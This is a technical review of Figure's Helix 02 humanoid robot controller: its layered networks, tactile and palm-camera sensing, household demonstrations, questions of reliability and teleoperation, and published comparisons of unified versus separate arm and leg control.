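S1 has to be faster because it corrects the hands. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 2.5 mm between consecutive sets of targets. The age of the images also limits how accurately S1 can correct the hands. Figure states that Figure 03's cameras have twice the frame rate and a quarter of the delay of the previous generation, but doesn't give absolute values for either. If the delay fell from 80 to 20 milliseconds, for example, the same hand would move 1 cm instead of 4 cm before its image reached the network. S1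 probably issues several sets of targets for each new image, using touch and joint readings between images.

S0's higher rate probably matters most for impacts. Suppose a heel comes down at 0.3 m/s, and the sole and floor together compress by 1 mm for every 100 newtons. In 5 milliseconds the heel would sink 1.5 mm and the force would rise by 150 newtons, a quarter of the robot's weight. In the 1 millisecond between two S0 commands, the force would rise by only 30 newtons, so S0 can soften the ankle while the force is still small.

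### What palm cameras and touch add

When the robot reaches into a cabinet to put a bowl away, its arm and the bowl block the view from the head. Figure added a wide-angle camera to each palm to give the robot a second, closer view of what it is grasping. Helix 02 is the company's first demonstration of networks that depend on these cameras and on touch.

The palm camera also helps when the body is moving. It travels with the hand, so it shows where the bowl is relative to the hand, whichever part of the body has moved. It is also more accurate because it is closer to the bowl. A one-degree error in a camera's direction causes a position error of 12 mm at a distance of 0.7 m, but less than 2 mm at 10 cm.

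This view can show that the hand is 2 cm too far left but not whether the arm or the legs should correct it, so S1 still needs the head cameras and proprioception. As the fingers close, the object may fill the whole image, and touch then becomes the better source of information.

Each fingertip sensor can detect a force of three grams, or about 0.03 newtons, roughly the weight of a paperclip. That is far below the force needed to hold a bowl. To hold a 0.4 kg bowl between the thumb and fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each side has to press with

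0.4 × 9.81 / (2 × 0.5) = 3.9 newtons.

If a footstep accelerates the hand upwards at 5 m/s², about the average that Li and colleagues measured for a small humanoid stepping on the spot, the required force rises by half, to 5.9 newtons. The robot can grip that hard all the time, which may be fine for a steel bowl but not for a paper cup, or it can grip more gently and tighten its fingers when its touch sensors detect that the object is about to slip.

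A dropped object falls 5 mm in 32 milliseconds. S1 can issue six sets of targets in that time, whereas the original S2 would often have produced no new goal. According to Figure, the sensors allow Helix to distinguish a secure grip from an impending slip before the object moves. The three-gram threshold only partly supports this claim, because it is the lightest touch the sensor registers, not the smallest change it can measure when the fingers are already pressing with 4 newtons.

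Other engineers have also combined vision and touch. *VTAP Gripper* (Zhou, Athar and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-fingered gripper with touch sensors in its fingers and a movable palm that has both vision and touch sensing. The palm locates an object from a distance, then senses contact with it. This supports Figure's choice of sensors but doesn't show how much they contribute to Helix 02. Figure could measure that by repeating a task with the palm cameras or touch sensors switched off, but it has not published such a test.

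Figure demonstrated the new senses in four tasks:

- **Bottle cap:** one hand holds the bottle while the other unscrews the cap, without slipping or crushing the bottle.
- **Pill:** the robot takes a single pill from an organiser, often with the pill out of the head cameras' view.
- **Syringe:** the robot pushes out exactly 5 ml, although the plunger's resistance varies.
- **Metal parts:** the robot picks small pieces from a pile that shifts as it works. The parts came from Figure's own factory.

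The syringe task is the easiest of the four to quantify. In a syringe with an inner diameter of 15 mm, 5 ml corresponds to 28 mm of plunger travel, and stopping 1 mm late adds about 0.18 ml, an error of 3.5 percent. Touch can help the robot push smoothly when the plunger sticks, but the volume depends on how far the plunger moves. Figure did not report how close the robot came to 5 ml, or a success rate for any of the four tasks.

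These four tasks test the hands much more than the connection between hands and legs, and a robot bolted to a table could do them all. When the fingers hold the barrel of a syringe and the thumb pushes the plunger, the two forces cancel within the hand and hardly reach the feet. Twisting the cap of a bottle held in the other hand also puts little force on the feet, because the forces cancel between the two hands.

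### What is single about the "single neural system"

Figure's technical description of Helix 02 includes three networks. S1 outputs joint targets, and only S0 outputs commands to the actuators. S0 does not receive the palm images or touch readings, so they can affect the motors only through S1's targets. Figure nevertheless calls Helix 02 "a single neural system" and says it connects every sensor directly to every actuator through one network. The Decoder used the heading "One neural network for the entire body".

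S1 is a single network that receives all the sensor data and sets the targets for the whole body, from finger movements of a millimetre to walks across a room. It doesn't need a program that switches from walking to grasping, or a velocity command that reduces the legs' task to three numbers. In Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, the robot sidesteps through the gap between a coffee table and a couch while handling objects. S1 can set the foot and hand positions for such a movement together.

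Figure trained S0 in simulation, without the kitchen tasks. In the original Helix, it used errors in the hand's movements to adjust the weights of both S1 and S2, but it does not say whether it trained the new S1 and S2 together in this way. Nothing in its description suggests that errors in the kitchen tasks, such as spilling a bowl, would be used to adjust S0's weights.

The original Helix divided control by body part, with one network for the arms and another controller for the legs. Helix 02 divides it mainly by speed, and both S1 and S0 cover the whole body. The main weakness of separate controllers was that the leg controller reacted to a reach only after it had begun to tip the robot. S1 can now move the hips back in the same set of targets that starts the reach.

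Dividing the work by speed also lets each layer learn from the data that suits it. S0 needs to train on falls, which are easy to simulate but can damage a real robot. S1 needs realistic images and contact with objects such as wet towels, which are hard to simulate. S2 benefits from pictures and text unrelated to robots. A single network from camera images to motor commands would have to learn all of this at once and run 1,000 times a second.

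Engineers can also change one layer without rebuilding the others. Figure gave this as a reason for separating S1 and S2 in the original Helix. It later reported that Helix 02 learned to tidy a living room and a bedroom from new data, with no change to the core algorithm. Figure does not say whether S0 stayed the same, but if it did, the robot did not have to relearn balance for each room.

This division causes a problem when S0 cannot meet all of S1's targets. If a person stumbled with a full bowl in their right hand and nothing in their left, they would throw out the left arm and keep the bowl level. As far as Figure's description goes, S0 receives no signal that one hand matters more than the other, so it may swing the bowl to keep the robot from falling. S1 has the images and touch readings that show which hand holds the bowl, but it can respond only by sending new targets. Engineers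 could reduce the problem by having S1 also send a weight for each target, to set how closely S0 follows it, but Figure does not mention such a signal.

Since Figure added stereo vision to S0 in the spring of 2026, both S0 and S1 receive images of the floor, which makes the boundary between them less clear. If S1 sets leg targets for level ground and S0 detects a step 18 cm high, the foot has to rise well above its target or it will hit the step. Figure has not explained how far S0 may depart from S1's targets, or whether S1 receives information about the step in time to keep the bowls level.

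## The kitchen, living room and bedroom demonstrations

Figure showed all three layers of Helix 02 working together in three household videos released in 2026. In the January video, a Figure 03 robot empties and refills a dishwasher. In the March video, one tidies a living room, and in the May video, two robots tidy a bedroom and make the bed.

Older designs could have done some of what the robots do in these videos. Two kinds are useful for comparison. In one, the robot stops walking before it uses its arms. In the other, which Figure itself used in September 2025, the robot's network steers the legs only through a velocity command.

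### Emptying and refilling a dishwasher

The kitchen run lasts four minutes. The robot walks to the dishwasher, takes out the clean dishes, carries them across the room and stacks them in cabinets, then loads the dishwasher and starts it. Figure counts 61 actions, all in the right order, with no resets or human intervention. That averages one action every four seconds, including the walking. When the Figure 03 came out three months earlier, a person still had to start the wash and help if the robot dropped something, according to TIME's *Robots Doing Dishes*.

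The robot walks with dishes in its hands for much of the run. A robot that stops walking to use its hands could also carry dishes, but it would have to halt at the dishwasher and again at the cabinet. If the run included ten trips with two stops each, and each stop took the three seconds assumed earlier, the run would take five minutes instead of four. A robot steered by velocity commands could keep moving, but its leg controller would have to compensate for the dishes without an advance signal from the network that picked them up.

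The dishes were plastic, as The Decoder noted, so the run was a mild test of balance. If a plastic plate weighs 150 g and a ceramic one 500 g, five plates held half a metre in front of a 60 kg robot would move the centre of mass forward by 0.6 cm for plastic and 2.0 cm for ceramic. Keeping the stack level during each step was probably harder than carrying its weight.

The robot closes a drawer with its hip while its hands are full. A robot that stops to act would normally put the dishes down, push the drawer with a hand and pick the dishes up again. Putting them down and picking them up would add about eight seconds at the run's average pace and require free counter space. A velocity-steered robot could bump the drawer with a sidestep, but its own leg controller would resist the movement. The forces are modest. If the drawer takes 20 newtons to close and the hip meets it 0.8 m above the floor,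 the pressure point under a 60 kg robot's feet has to move 20 × 0.8 / (60 × 9.81) = 0.027 m, or about 3 cm, away from the drawer. With both feet down, the robot has plenty of room for that shift.

Lifting the dishwasher door with a foot is harder because the robot has to balance on the other leg. If the raised leg weighs 9 kg and its centre of mass moves forward 25 cm, the robot's centre of mass moves forward almost 4 cm. Pushing up on the door with 30 newtons, 40 cm in front of the standing foot, means the pressure point under that foot has to shift about 2 cm further. Unless the trunk leans back, the total shift is nearly half the distance to the toes.

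A velocity command can't specify this movement. The Figure 03 isn't walking at that moment, so engineers could write a special routine for a robot that stops and then makes the same movement. They would have to write another routine for the drawer, and each would need its own test for whether the door or drawer had closed. Figure's achievement here is that one learned system produced both movements in the middle of a longer task.

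### Tidying a living room

In the March video, the robot sprays and wipes a table, collects toys, throws a pillow onto a couch and turns off the television with the remote. Folowosele (2026), in *Figure showcases Helix 02 powered humanoid robot cleaning a living room autonomously*, described the robot's pace as human. Folowosele also reported Figure's claim that the robot can work out tasks it has not been trained for. In its own post, Figure makes the narrower claim that Helix 02 learned this task from new data without new algorithms.

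The robot sidesteps through the gap between a coffee table and the couch while handling objects. A velocity command could have requested this sidestep, but executing it accurately would have been difficult. A body 30 cm deep in a gap 45 cm wide has 7.5 cm to spare in front and behind, and a heading error of 4 degrees uses this up in about 1.1 m. With velocity commands, the network would have to correct the heading from camera images throughout, without being able to choose where each foot lands.

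A robot that stops to handle objects would probably finish with the object, pull in its arms, cross the gap and then continue. It might also have to walk around the table instead. If its planner keeps it 10 cm from obstacles, as the household robot of Wang and colleagues does when it picks a new place to stand, a body 30 cm deep needs a gap of at least 50 cm.

Later the robot tucks a container under one arm so that both hands are free to pick up toys. The upper arm holding the container can't swing forward, so the hand on that side loses roughly the length of the upper arm in reach, perhaps 30 cm. The torso and legs have to make up the difference. The load also grows with each toy. A container that weighs 2 kg when full, held 25 cm to one side, moves the centre of mass sideways by 0.8 cm.

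A robot that stops walking to handle objects could most simply leave the container on the floor and bring each toy to it. If ten toys each need an extra return walk of 2 m at 0.4 m/s, that adds 50 seconds, not counting stops. A robot steered by velocity commands could carry the container as it walks, but it would need a body-height command or a separate routine to crouch for a toy.

The pillow throw tests balance more than walking. If a 4 kg arm reaches an average speed of 2 m/s in 0.3 seconds while a 0.5 kg pillow reaches 4 m/s, the body has to supply about 33 newtons. At shoulder height, this force moves the required centre of pressure under the feet nearly 7 cm towards the heels. The model-based whole-body controllers of 2015 could in principle have calculated such a throw with both feet planted, so the throw would not require Helix 02's kind of walking.

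### Two robots in a bedroom

Figure says its two robots reset the bedroom in under two minutes. They open a door, hang up clothes, put headphones on a stand, close a book, throw away a piece of rubbish, push a chair under a desk and make the bed. Their combined working time is therefore at most four minutes, about the same as in the kitchen run.

To open the door, a robot presses the lever, pulls the door inward and repositions its body as the door swings. A handle 75 cm from the hinge travels 1.2 m, about twice a comfortable reach, while the door turns through 90 degrees. The robot therefore has to step while it holds the handle, or let go and finish opening the door another way.

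A robot that stops to act can open a pull door in stages. It pulls the door ajar with its feet planted, releases the handle, steps out of the way and pushes the door open with the other hand. IHMC's humanoid Nadia used a state machine for pull doors in 2024, so Figure's robot was not the first humanoid to open one. With velocity commands, the difficulty is matching the robot's walking speed to the handle's movement. If the robot backs away 5 cm/s too fast for two seconds, its arm has to absorb 10 cm of error. Any error the arm cannot absorb makes the robot pull on the handle, which can tip it forward.

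For the rubbish bin, the robot shifts its weight onto one leg, presses the pedal with the other foot and drops the rubbish in. If its feet are 20 cm apart, its centre of mass has to move about 10 cm sideways before it can lift either foot. A velocity command cannot specify this movement, as Hu and colleagues found with their own pedal bin. A good alternative for a robot that stops to act would be to hold the rubbish in one hand and lift the lid with the other. Like the dishwasher door, the pedal shows whole-body control but does not require the robot to walk and handle objects at the same time.

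Making the bed is the most unusual part of the three videos. Both robots run the same policy, with no shared planner and no messages between them, and each sees the other only through its own cameras. When one pulls on the comforter, it also pulls on the other robot. A tension of 20 newtons at a height of 1 m moves the point where the robot's feet must press to keep it balanced 3.4 cm towards the bed, and this tension disappears if the partner lets go. Robots controlled by state machines would normally need a program to assign the sides and make each robot wait until the other had a grip. Robots steered by velocity commands could sidestep along the bed, but their leg controllers would not anticipate the partner's pull.

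Figure says each robot infers its partner's intent from motion. The video also fits a simpler explanation, that both robots learned the same routine and started it from familiar positions. Unnamed critics cited by index.vn suspected something similar. Figure could test this by delaying one robot or starting it on the wrong side of the bed, but its post mentions no such trial. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* (2026) quotes Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, saying the robots are "better at it than most humans", but one successful run in under two minutes supports at most a claim about speed.

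### Were people controlling the robots?

The videos would provide almost no evidence about Helix 02 if a hidden operator controlled the robot. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (June 2026), Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advised viewers to assume that a person may be in control unless the makers explicitly say otherwise. Figure did say otherwise, describing the January videos as "fully autonomous, not teleoperated". When Elon Musk, whose company Tesla builds a competing humanoid, asked about the living room video, Adcock replied "Fully autonomous", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia-Backed Figure Shows Humanoid Robot* (2026).

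The question came up again in May, when some viewers of a live stream of Figure's robots sorting packages thought a robot's hand gestures looked like a human operator's. In Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Adcock said there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that Helix 02 ran entirely on the robots' own computers. He said a robot sometimes raises its left hand out of the way when it turns left for packages, and that viewers would see this at every such turn.

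A human-looking gesture is weak evidence about whether a robot was being teleoperated. S0 learned from recordings of people, and if S1 also learned from teleoperated examples, as the original Helix did, the robot could reproduce an operator's habits while running autonomously. The length of the stream is better evidence of autonomy. By Adcock's count, the robots handled close to 60,000 packages in about 50 hours, or one every three seconds. Operators could have worked in shifts, but hiding them for that long would have been much harder than hiding one for a four-minute video.

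However, the stream showed package sorting at a conveyor, so it only indirectly supports the household videos. An independent observer could determine whether a hidden operator is involved by watching the kitchen run with the robot's network connection off. For now, the evidence is mainly Figure's explicit statements. They deserve some weight because they would be false, not just incomplete, if there were a hidden operator.

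A robot working without an operator can still receive help with planning. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, says that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them track their progress through a task. The review doesn't say whether the robot in the kitchen demonstration used this connection.

### What one successful run can show

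If the robot worked as Figure describes, the kitchen video shows that Helix 02 can complete the whole sequence. Rivière and Denain called it the most complete dishwasher demonstration by any robot, though they noted that the robot handled only larger items and no cutlery. They estimated that it worked roughly 40 percent slower than a person.

A video of the whole task is also more informative than a series of short clips. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, said of a video of Tesla's humanoid that when no single shot captures a whole task, the robot usually isn't performing it well (NYU, *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*). Figure describes the kitchen run as one continuous task, so viewers can see the transitions between walking and handling objects, where many earlier systems failed.

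The four-minute video cannot show how often the robot succeeds, and Figure published no success rate or number of attempts for any of the three household videos. A robot that completed the run only once in 23 attempts could produce the same video as one that succeeded every time. If each attempt took ten minutes, including the time to put the dishes back, the team could expect to film a perfect run with the less reliable robot in about four hours.

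Even a success on the first try would be weak evidence of reliability, since a robot with a 5 percent success rate would also succeed on its first try one time in 20. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at least 90 percent, Figure would need 29 successful runs in a row. At the same ten minutes per run, that would take about five hours, not much longer than filming a robot with a 5 percent success rate until it succeeded once.

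### How errors add up over 61 actions

Long tasks demand very reliable actions. If each of the 61 actions succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, and any failure ends the run, the chance of completing it is

0.99⁶¹ = 0.54.

A robot that gets 99 percent of its actions right would still fail nearly half of its 61-action runs. To have a 90 percent chance of completing a run, it would need a success rate of about 99.8 percent per action (0.9^(1/61)), or roughly one failure in 580 actions.

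This calculation treats every error as final. Figure mentions "implicit error recovery" in the kitchen run, presumably meaning that the network corrects its mistakes as part of its normal behaviour, without a separate recovery program. If an action goes wrong at first with probability q, and the robot then puts it right with probability r, the chance of completing the run becomes

(1 − q(1 − r))⁶¹.

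The table shows how much difference it makes if the robot corrects nine errors out of ten.

| Actions that succeed at first | Runs completed without recovery | Average attempts per completed run, without recovery | Runs completed if the robot corrects 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | about 620 | 54% |
| 95% | 4% | 23 | 74% |
| 99% | 54% | 1.8 | 94% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 1.1 | 99% |

A robot that can recover from errors does better when 5 percent of its actions go wrong than a robot that can't recover does when 1 percent go wrong. At the 5 percent rate, the robot has to correct about three errors per run, which adds only about half a minute at ten seconds each.

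The same reasoning applies on a much shorter time scale. Figure describes the bedroom run as "thousands of consecutive correct decisions", but the robot can recover from small errors. If its hand drifts 2 mm off course, the next few joint targets can bring it back. S1 issues 24,000 sets of these targets in two minutes. If every set had to be right, a 90 percent chance of finishing would require an error rate of no more than about one set in 228,000.

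Recovery works only if the robot detects the error and can still undo it. The plastic dishes matter here too, because a robot can pick up a plastic bowl it has dropped, but a broken glass ends the run and leaves shards on the floor. Tony Zhao, who heads the competing home-robot company Sunday Robotics, publicly asked why Figure showed only plastic tableware, and Adcock responded with a video of a robot handling glassware, according to the Chinese technology magazine 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The video shows that the robot can handle glass, but working out how often it breaks one would again require knowing the number of attempts.

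Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the dishes are easy to reach and each action succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, while in the tenth they are awkwardly placed and the rate falls to 91 percent. The average over all actions is still 99 percent, but the robot now completes about 85 percent of its runs instead of 54, because the errors are concentrated in a few bad runs. The average success rate per action is therefore not enough to predict how often the robot will complete a long task. Figure would have to count complete runs, as it later did for the next version of Helix.

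The count of 61 also calls for some caution because Figure does not list the actions or define what counts as one. If "pick up the bowl and put it in the cabinet" counts as one action, 99 percent is a much higher standard than if it counts as four.

### Other rooms and other objects

Even a very high success rate in Figure's kitchen would not show how well the robot would do in a different one. Tangermann, in *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*, was impressed by the run but wondered how the robot would do in a messier kitchen, and The Decoder raised the same doubt about a different layout. 极客公园 described the well-lit show home as one of the most common complaints about Figure's demonstrations. The complaint is reasonable because Helix 02 learned from data collected in the settings where it would work. Figure writes that a living room "changes constantly",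 but its video shows one room in one starting arrangement.

A new room is a harder test of how well the robot coordinates its arms and legs than a new object is. The robot has to bend further to reach a counter that is 10 cm lower, and a narrower gap beside the dishwasher leaves it fewer places to put its feet.

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass, in any environment, is much harder than doing a backflip in one demonstration. He was speaking about humanoid videos in general, and he argued for large-scale measurements in real environments. Levine also co-founded Physical Intelligence, another competitor of Figure's, which emphasises this kind of result. Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots made beds and put away clothes in homes that were not in their training data,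 though often not on the first try. As of early 2026, Physical Intelligence had better evidence that its robots could work in new homes, while Figure had the longer continuous task on two legs.

Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, expects robots to need much more data to work in many rooms than in one. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make Physical Intelligence's robots fail. He estimates that each step towards more general skills takes about ten times as much data, so collecting it takes weeks or months instead of days.

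## Published tests of joint and separate control of arms and legs

Figure has not published a test that repeats Helix 02's tasks on the same robot with separate controllers for the arms and legs. Engineers would need such a test to measure how much Helix 02 gains from joint control. Other groups have compared the two approaches since 2025, mostly on the small Unitree G1. Their results conflict, partly because researchers use "unified control" to mean different things.

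### Three meanings of unified control

The term can mean that one network moves both the arms and legs. It can also mean that engineers train the arm and leg networks together, so each adapts to the other. Or it can mean that information passes between the arms and legs during a movement, so the legs can respond to a reach before it tips the robot.

A robot's leg and arm networks can train together without sharing all their readings. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) describes a G1 robot with one network for its 12 leg joints and another for its right arm. In the initial design, both networks trained under a single critic, which estimated their combined future reward from leg and arm readings. The leg network received no readings from the arm. It could learn to cope with typical arm movements, but could detect a particular reach only once the body began to move.

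A controller can be difficult to classify as one network or several. *PILOT* (2026) presents a single policy for the whole body, but that policy contains several "experts", smaller networks that can specialise, to keep walking and arm work from interfering with each other.

### FALCON: two networks that practise under load

Zhang and colleagues gave FALCON separate policies for the legs and arms to keep one half of the body from dominating the other. Suppose a simulated robot stumbles while its arms follow their targets well. A single policy gets one combined reward, so the good arm movement earns little credit. FALCON rewards the leg policy for matching the requested speed, height and stance, and separately rewards the arm policy for matching its joint targets. The single policy that the researchers trained for comparison took longer to settle on consistent commands, especially for the arms.

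FALCON's two networks still share information. Each receives the last five readings from every joint, the body's rotation and tilt, and the last five commands to the whole body. The leg network therefore has the arms' posture and previous commands. It is less clear whether the leg network also has the arms' next target, because Zhang and colleagues write that the networks share commands, but their equations give the leg network only the walking commands.

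Both networks trained together while the simulation pushed and pulled on the robot's hands. The forces had to be large enough to be useful practice without exceeding what the motors could hold. In each direction, every arm joint allows a force of up to

(torque limit − torque needed to hold up the arm) / lever arm,

and the weakest joint sets the maximum. If a shoulder motor has 20 newton metres to spare and the lever arm is 40 cm, it allows 50 newtons. If a wrist motor has 3 newton metres to spare at 10 cm, it allows only 30, so the limit for the whole arm is 30 newtons. Training started with a small fraction of the limit and raised it over time. While the robot walked, the horizontal part of the force always opposed its motion, as a heavy cart would.

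The leg network learns to resist the load because it receives less reward when it fails to. The G1 weighs about 340 newtons. If a horizontal pull of 50 newtons acts on its hands at a height of 0.8 m, the center of pressure under its feet has to move by 50 × 0.8 / 340 = 0.12 m. That is too far for a small foot, so the robot has to lean against the pull to avoid slowing down or falling. Only the critic receives the exact force, so the leg network has to infer it from recent joint and body readings.

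Zhang and colleagues then had a real G1 walk at 0.5 m/s with 1.2 kg in each hand while its arms held a fixed posture. They compared FALCON with two designs also trained with forces applied to the hands. In the first, a learned policy controlled the legs and the spring-and-damper rule from the first section controlled the arms.

| Design | Error in arm posture | Error in walking speed |
|---|---|---|
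| Learned legs, spring-and-damper arms | 1.81 | 0.40 |
| One policy for the whole body | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| FALCON | 0.39 | 0.42 |

FALCON's arms were much more accurate than those of the other designs, but its legs were no better than the separately controlled ones. In simulation, practice under load helped the legs most. At half the maximum force, it reduced the walking error from 0.66 to 0.38 in the design with spring-and-damper arms, from 0.67 to 0.32 in the single policy, and from 0.66 to 0.30 in FALCON.

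At full force in simulation, FALCON's arm error was 0.37 and the single policy's was 0.73. FALCON had two networks and two rewards, while the single policy had one network and one combined reward, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped. The choice of training forces also had a large effect. When the researchers chose them without checking the motors' torque limits, FALCON's arm error under large forces was 0.61, compared with 0.36 when they checked.

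A Carnegie Mellon University team that included some of FALCON's developers first controlled a robot's legs with a learned policy and its arms with calculated torques, then adopted FALCON to carry loaded totes. FALCON's training includes forces on the hands but no twisting loads or contact with other parts of the body, so it would not prepare a robot to close a drawer with its hip.

### ULC: one network for the whole body

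Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of networks in *ULC*. Their controller, also for the G1, is a single policy that sets targets for the legs, waist and arms. It receives commands for walking velocity, hip height, torso orientation and the position of each arm joint. Because the policy has the arm commands when it sets the leg targets, it can shift the hips as a reach begins.

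Sun and colleagues taught the skills in order so that one would not crowd out another. The simulated robot first learned to walk at a requested velocity, then to change its height, and finally to move its torso and arms. The commands became harder only while the robot kept earning high rewards for the skills it already had. The researchers also added up to 2 kg to the wrists at random and rewarded the robot for keeping its centre of mass above the midpoint between its ankles.

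In simulation, ULC's arm joints were off by an average of 0.04 radians, compared with 0.08 for FALCON. Its walking speed was off by 0.10 m/s, compared with 0.16. With 2 kg on the wrists, the arm errors were 0.05 and 0.11 radians. (These figures are on a different scale from the errors in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.)

Results for other controllers in the same comparison show that a single network isn't always better. R²S², another single policy, had an arm error of 0.10 radians, worse than FALCON's. AMO walked most accurately, with a speed error of 0.08 m/s. It combines a learned policy for the legs and waist with spring-and-damper control of the arms.

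Sun and colleagues also removed parts of their training method one at a time. The full policy adds a correction to the requested arm position instead of calculating arm commands from scratch. Without this correction, arm error under the 2 kg load rose from 0.05 to 0.12 radians, slightly worse than FALCON's. Without the random wrist weights, the error rose to 0.10. These two techniques therefore account for much of ULC's advantage, and a design with two networks could use both.

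The comparison also favours ULC in some ways. Its developers ran the tests, using either released versions of the other controllers or their own reconstructions. They tested each controller within its own range of commands, and the controllers had trained with different loads and disturbances. They report no success rates for household tasks. A person controlled the robot remotely in their demonstrations, such as putting bread in a refrigerator.

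*BAT* (2026) compares a FALCON-style pair of policies, without the force training, with a single policy on 5,171 recorded human movements. The pair generally followed the arm movements better, while the single policy followed the leg movements better and was more stable when running or jogging. But the single policy received the recorded leg movements as targets. The pair's leg policy received only general walking commands, so it had little chance of matching the recorded movements.

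A newer test, *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), measures completed tasks. It trained two vision-language-action models (VLAs) to work with each of five whole-body controllers on ten simulated bathroom tasks. With one of the VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the robot completed the most short tasks using ALMI, a controller with separate leg and arm policies. However, it fell more often in those successful runs than it did with SONIC, the single motion tracker by Luo and colleagues. SONIC also used the least power with both VLAs. Each controller needed its own demonstrations and command format, so the test cannot isolate the effect of having one policy or two from other differences between the systems.

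### WholeBodyVLA: one model chooses the steps and the grasps

All of these controllers follow commands, so even a perfectly accurate one will fail if the commands put the robot in the wrong place. Jiang and colleagues tested whether it helps to have one model choose both where the robot steps and how it grasps. Their WholeBodyVLA runs on the AgiBot X2 humanoid and uses a separate policy to move the legs.

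For comparison, Jiang and colleagues built a modular pipeline in which a person walked the robot into position with a joystick while seeing its view through a headset. WholeBodyVLA then did the arm work, and the person took control again for the next walk. The researchers consider this close to the best that a modular pipeline could do, since a person should navigate at least as well as software. However, the person had not helped collect the training data, and so had little idea of the positions from which the model had learned to grasp.

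Each task had two parts, and a robot that failed the first automatically failed the second. Two judges scored 25 attempts per task without knowing which system was running.

| Part of the task | WholeBodyVLA alone | Person steering, WholeBodyVLA for the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a paper bag | 23 | 22 |
| Sidestep, squat and put the bag in a carton | 13 | 12 |
| Squat and grasp a box | 19 | 9 |
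| Stand up, turn and put the box on a cart | 17 | 9 |
| Grasp the handle of a 50 kg cart | 23 | 22 |
| Push the cart forward | 22 | 22 |
| Total out of 150 | 117 (78%) | 96 (64%) |

Of the joint model's 21 extra successes, 18 came from the box task. There, the joint model mainly removed failures to grasp the box after squatting, since the person-steered robot completed the task every time it picked up the box. Jiang and colleagues do not break down the pipeline's failures by cause, but a poor standing position is a likely one. They consider it a common weakness of modular systems, and a robot has to be at the right height, distance and angle all at once to grip a box with both hands.

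The joint model did hardly any better in the other two tasks. The failures described in the first section, in which the robot stopped in slightly the wrong place, happened with the joint model.

Choosing steps and grasps jointly was not enough by itself to beat the person-steered pipeline. Two other VLAs that chose both, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, used the same leg policy and the same robot demonstrations but scored lower than the pipeline, at 42 and 57 percent. WholeBodyVLA itself fell from 78 to 39 percent without its pretraining on video, which included about 300 hours recorded by people walking up to objects. That drop is nearly three times its 14-point lead over the pipeline. The pipeline's arm model had the same pretraining, so better data does not explain that lead.

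### OpenHLM: what the leg controller receives

WholeBodyVLA sends the legs only a direction and a height. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when a VLA can set a target for every leg joint, as System 1 (S1) does in Helix 02. They recorded 40 demonstrations per task on a G1 through each of three interfaces and trained a VLA on each set.

The first interface controlled the arms and legs separately, using a velocity and a height for the legs. The second sent targets for every joint to SONIC. The third also used SONIC but specified only the head and hand positions and a walking command, and a planner computed the leg movements.

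On a task that involved moving a cola can, the VLA with targets for every joint averaged 86.7 percent progress, compared with 66.7 percent for separate control and 40.0 percent for the third interface. With only five attempts each, the 20-point gap between the first two is barely larger than its standard error of about 17 points, so it could easily be chance. The 46.7-point gap between the first and third, which both use SONIC, is more than four times its standard error.

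The second and third interfaces used the same whole-body tracker, but the robot did much worse when the commands left out the legs. It often stalled in front of the can, and it could not squat to a low shelf or press a pedal. A single whole-body controller is therefore of limited use if the model sending it commands cannot specify leg movements.

The interface also affected how smoothly the robot moved. In the demonstrations of the cola task, the body's average vibration was 0.439 under separate control and 0.187 with targets for every joint. Steadier motion probably makes the images clearer and the hand easier to control, but it also means the VLAs learned from demonstrations of different quality, so the test compares ways of collecting data as well as ways of controlling the robot.

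Hu and colleagues also tested giving the tracker the requested motion between 0 and 0.6 seconds in advance. They found that 0.2 seconds, about two thirds of the pendulum's time scale, gave a good balance between smooth walking and accurate handling.

In a longer task, the robot had to collect two pieces of fruit from tables of different heights and put them on a tall shelf. Hu and colleagues' system averaged 87.5 percent progress, while two VLAs with separate leg control, GR00T N1.6 and Ψ₀, averaged 57.5 and 48.8 percent. Joint control may not explain the whole gap, because those two VLAs also had trouble with grasping and repeated a standard arm movement instead of reaching for the requested fruit. Hu and colleagues' VLA was pretrained to handle objects using data from fixed and wheeled robots. In a separate test, their system's average progress fell from 91 to 60 percent without that pretraining.

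Success rates can vary widely between models that use the same controller. Wang, Han and colleagues ran 12 models on SONIC, and the models' average success on familiar tasks ranged from 15 to 80 percent. *MotionWAM* (2026) reports 76.1 percent success for a model that draws on video prediction, compared with 43.9 percent for the best alternative. It attributes part of this gap to joint commands for the arms and legs. But all the tested models sent their commands through the same SONIC interface, so the interface cannot explain the gap.

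### Atlas: a learned policy above a model-based controller

Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute used one network to command the hands and feet of an Atlas robot, without a learned balance controller. Toyota Research Institute (2025) announced the work on 20 August 2025, five months before Figure released Helix 02. This Atlas was a newer model than the one in the 2015 DARPA finals.

Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes a policy with 450 million parameters. It receives head-camera images, proprioception and a language instruction. It outputs positions and orientations for the hands, feet and torso, and commands for the neck and grippers. It predicts 1.6 seconds of movement at 30 commands per second and usually carries out the first 0.8 seconds before predicting again.

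An uncorrected balance error would grow about 14-fold in 0.8 seconds, so a model predictive controller (MPC) handles balance. An MPC uses equations of motion to plan a short time ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then calculates a new one. It is a form of the model-based control described earlier, but it optimises over that short period instead of only the present instant.

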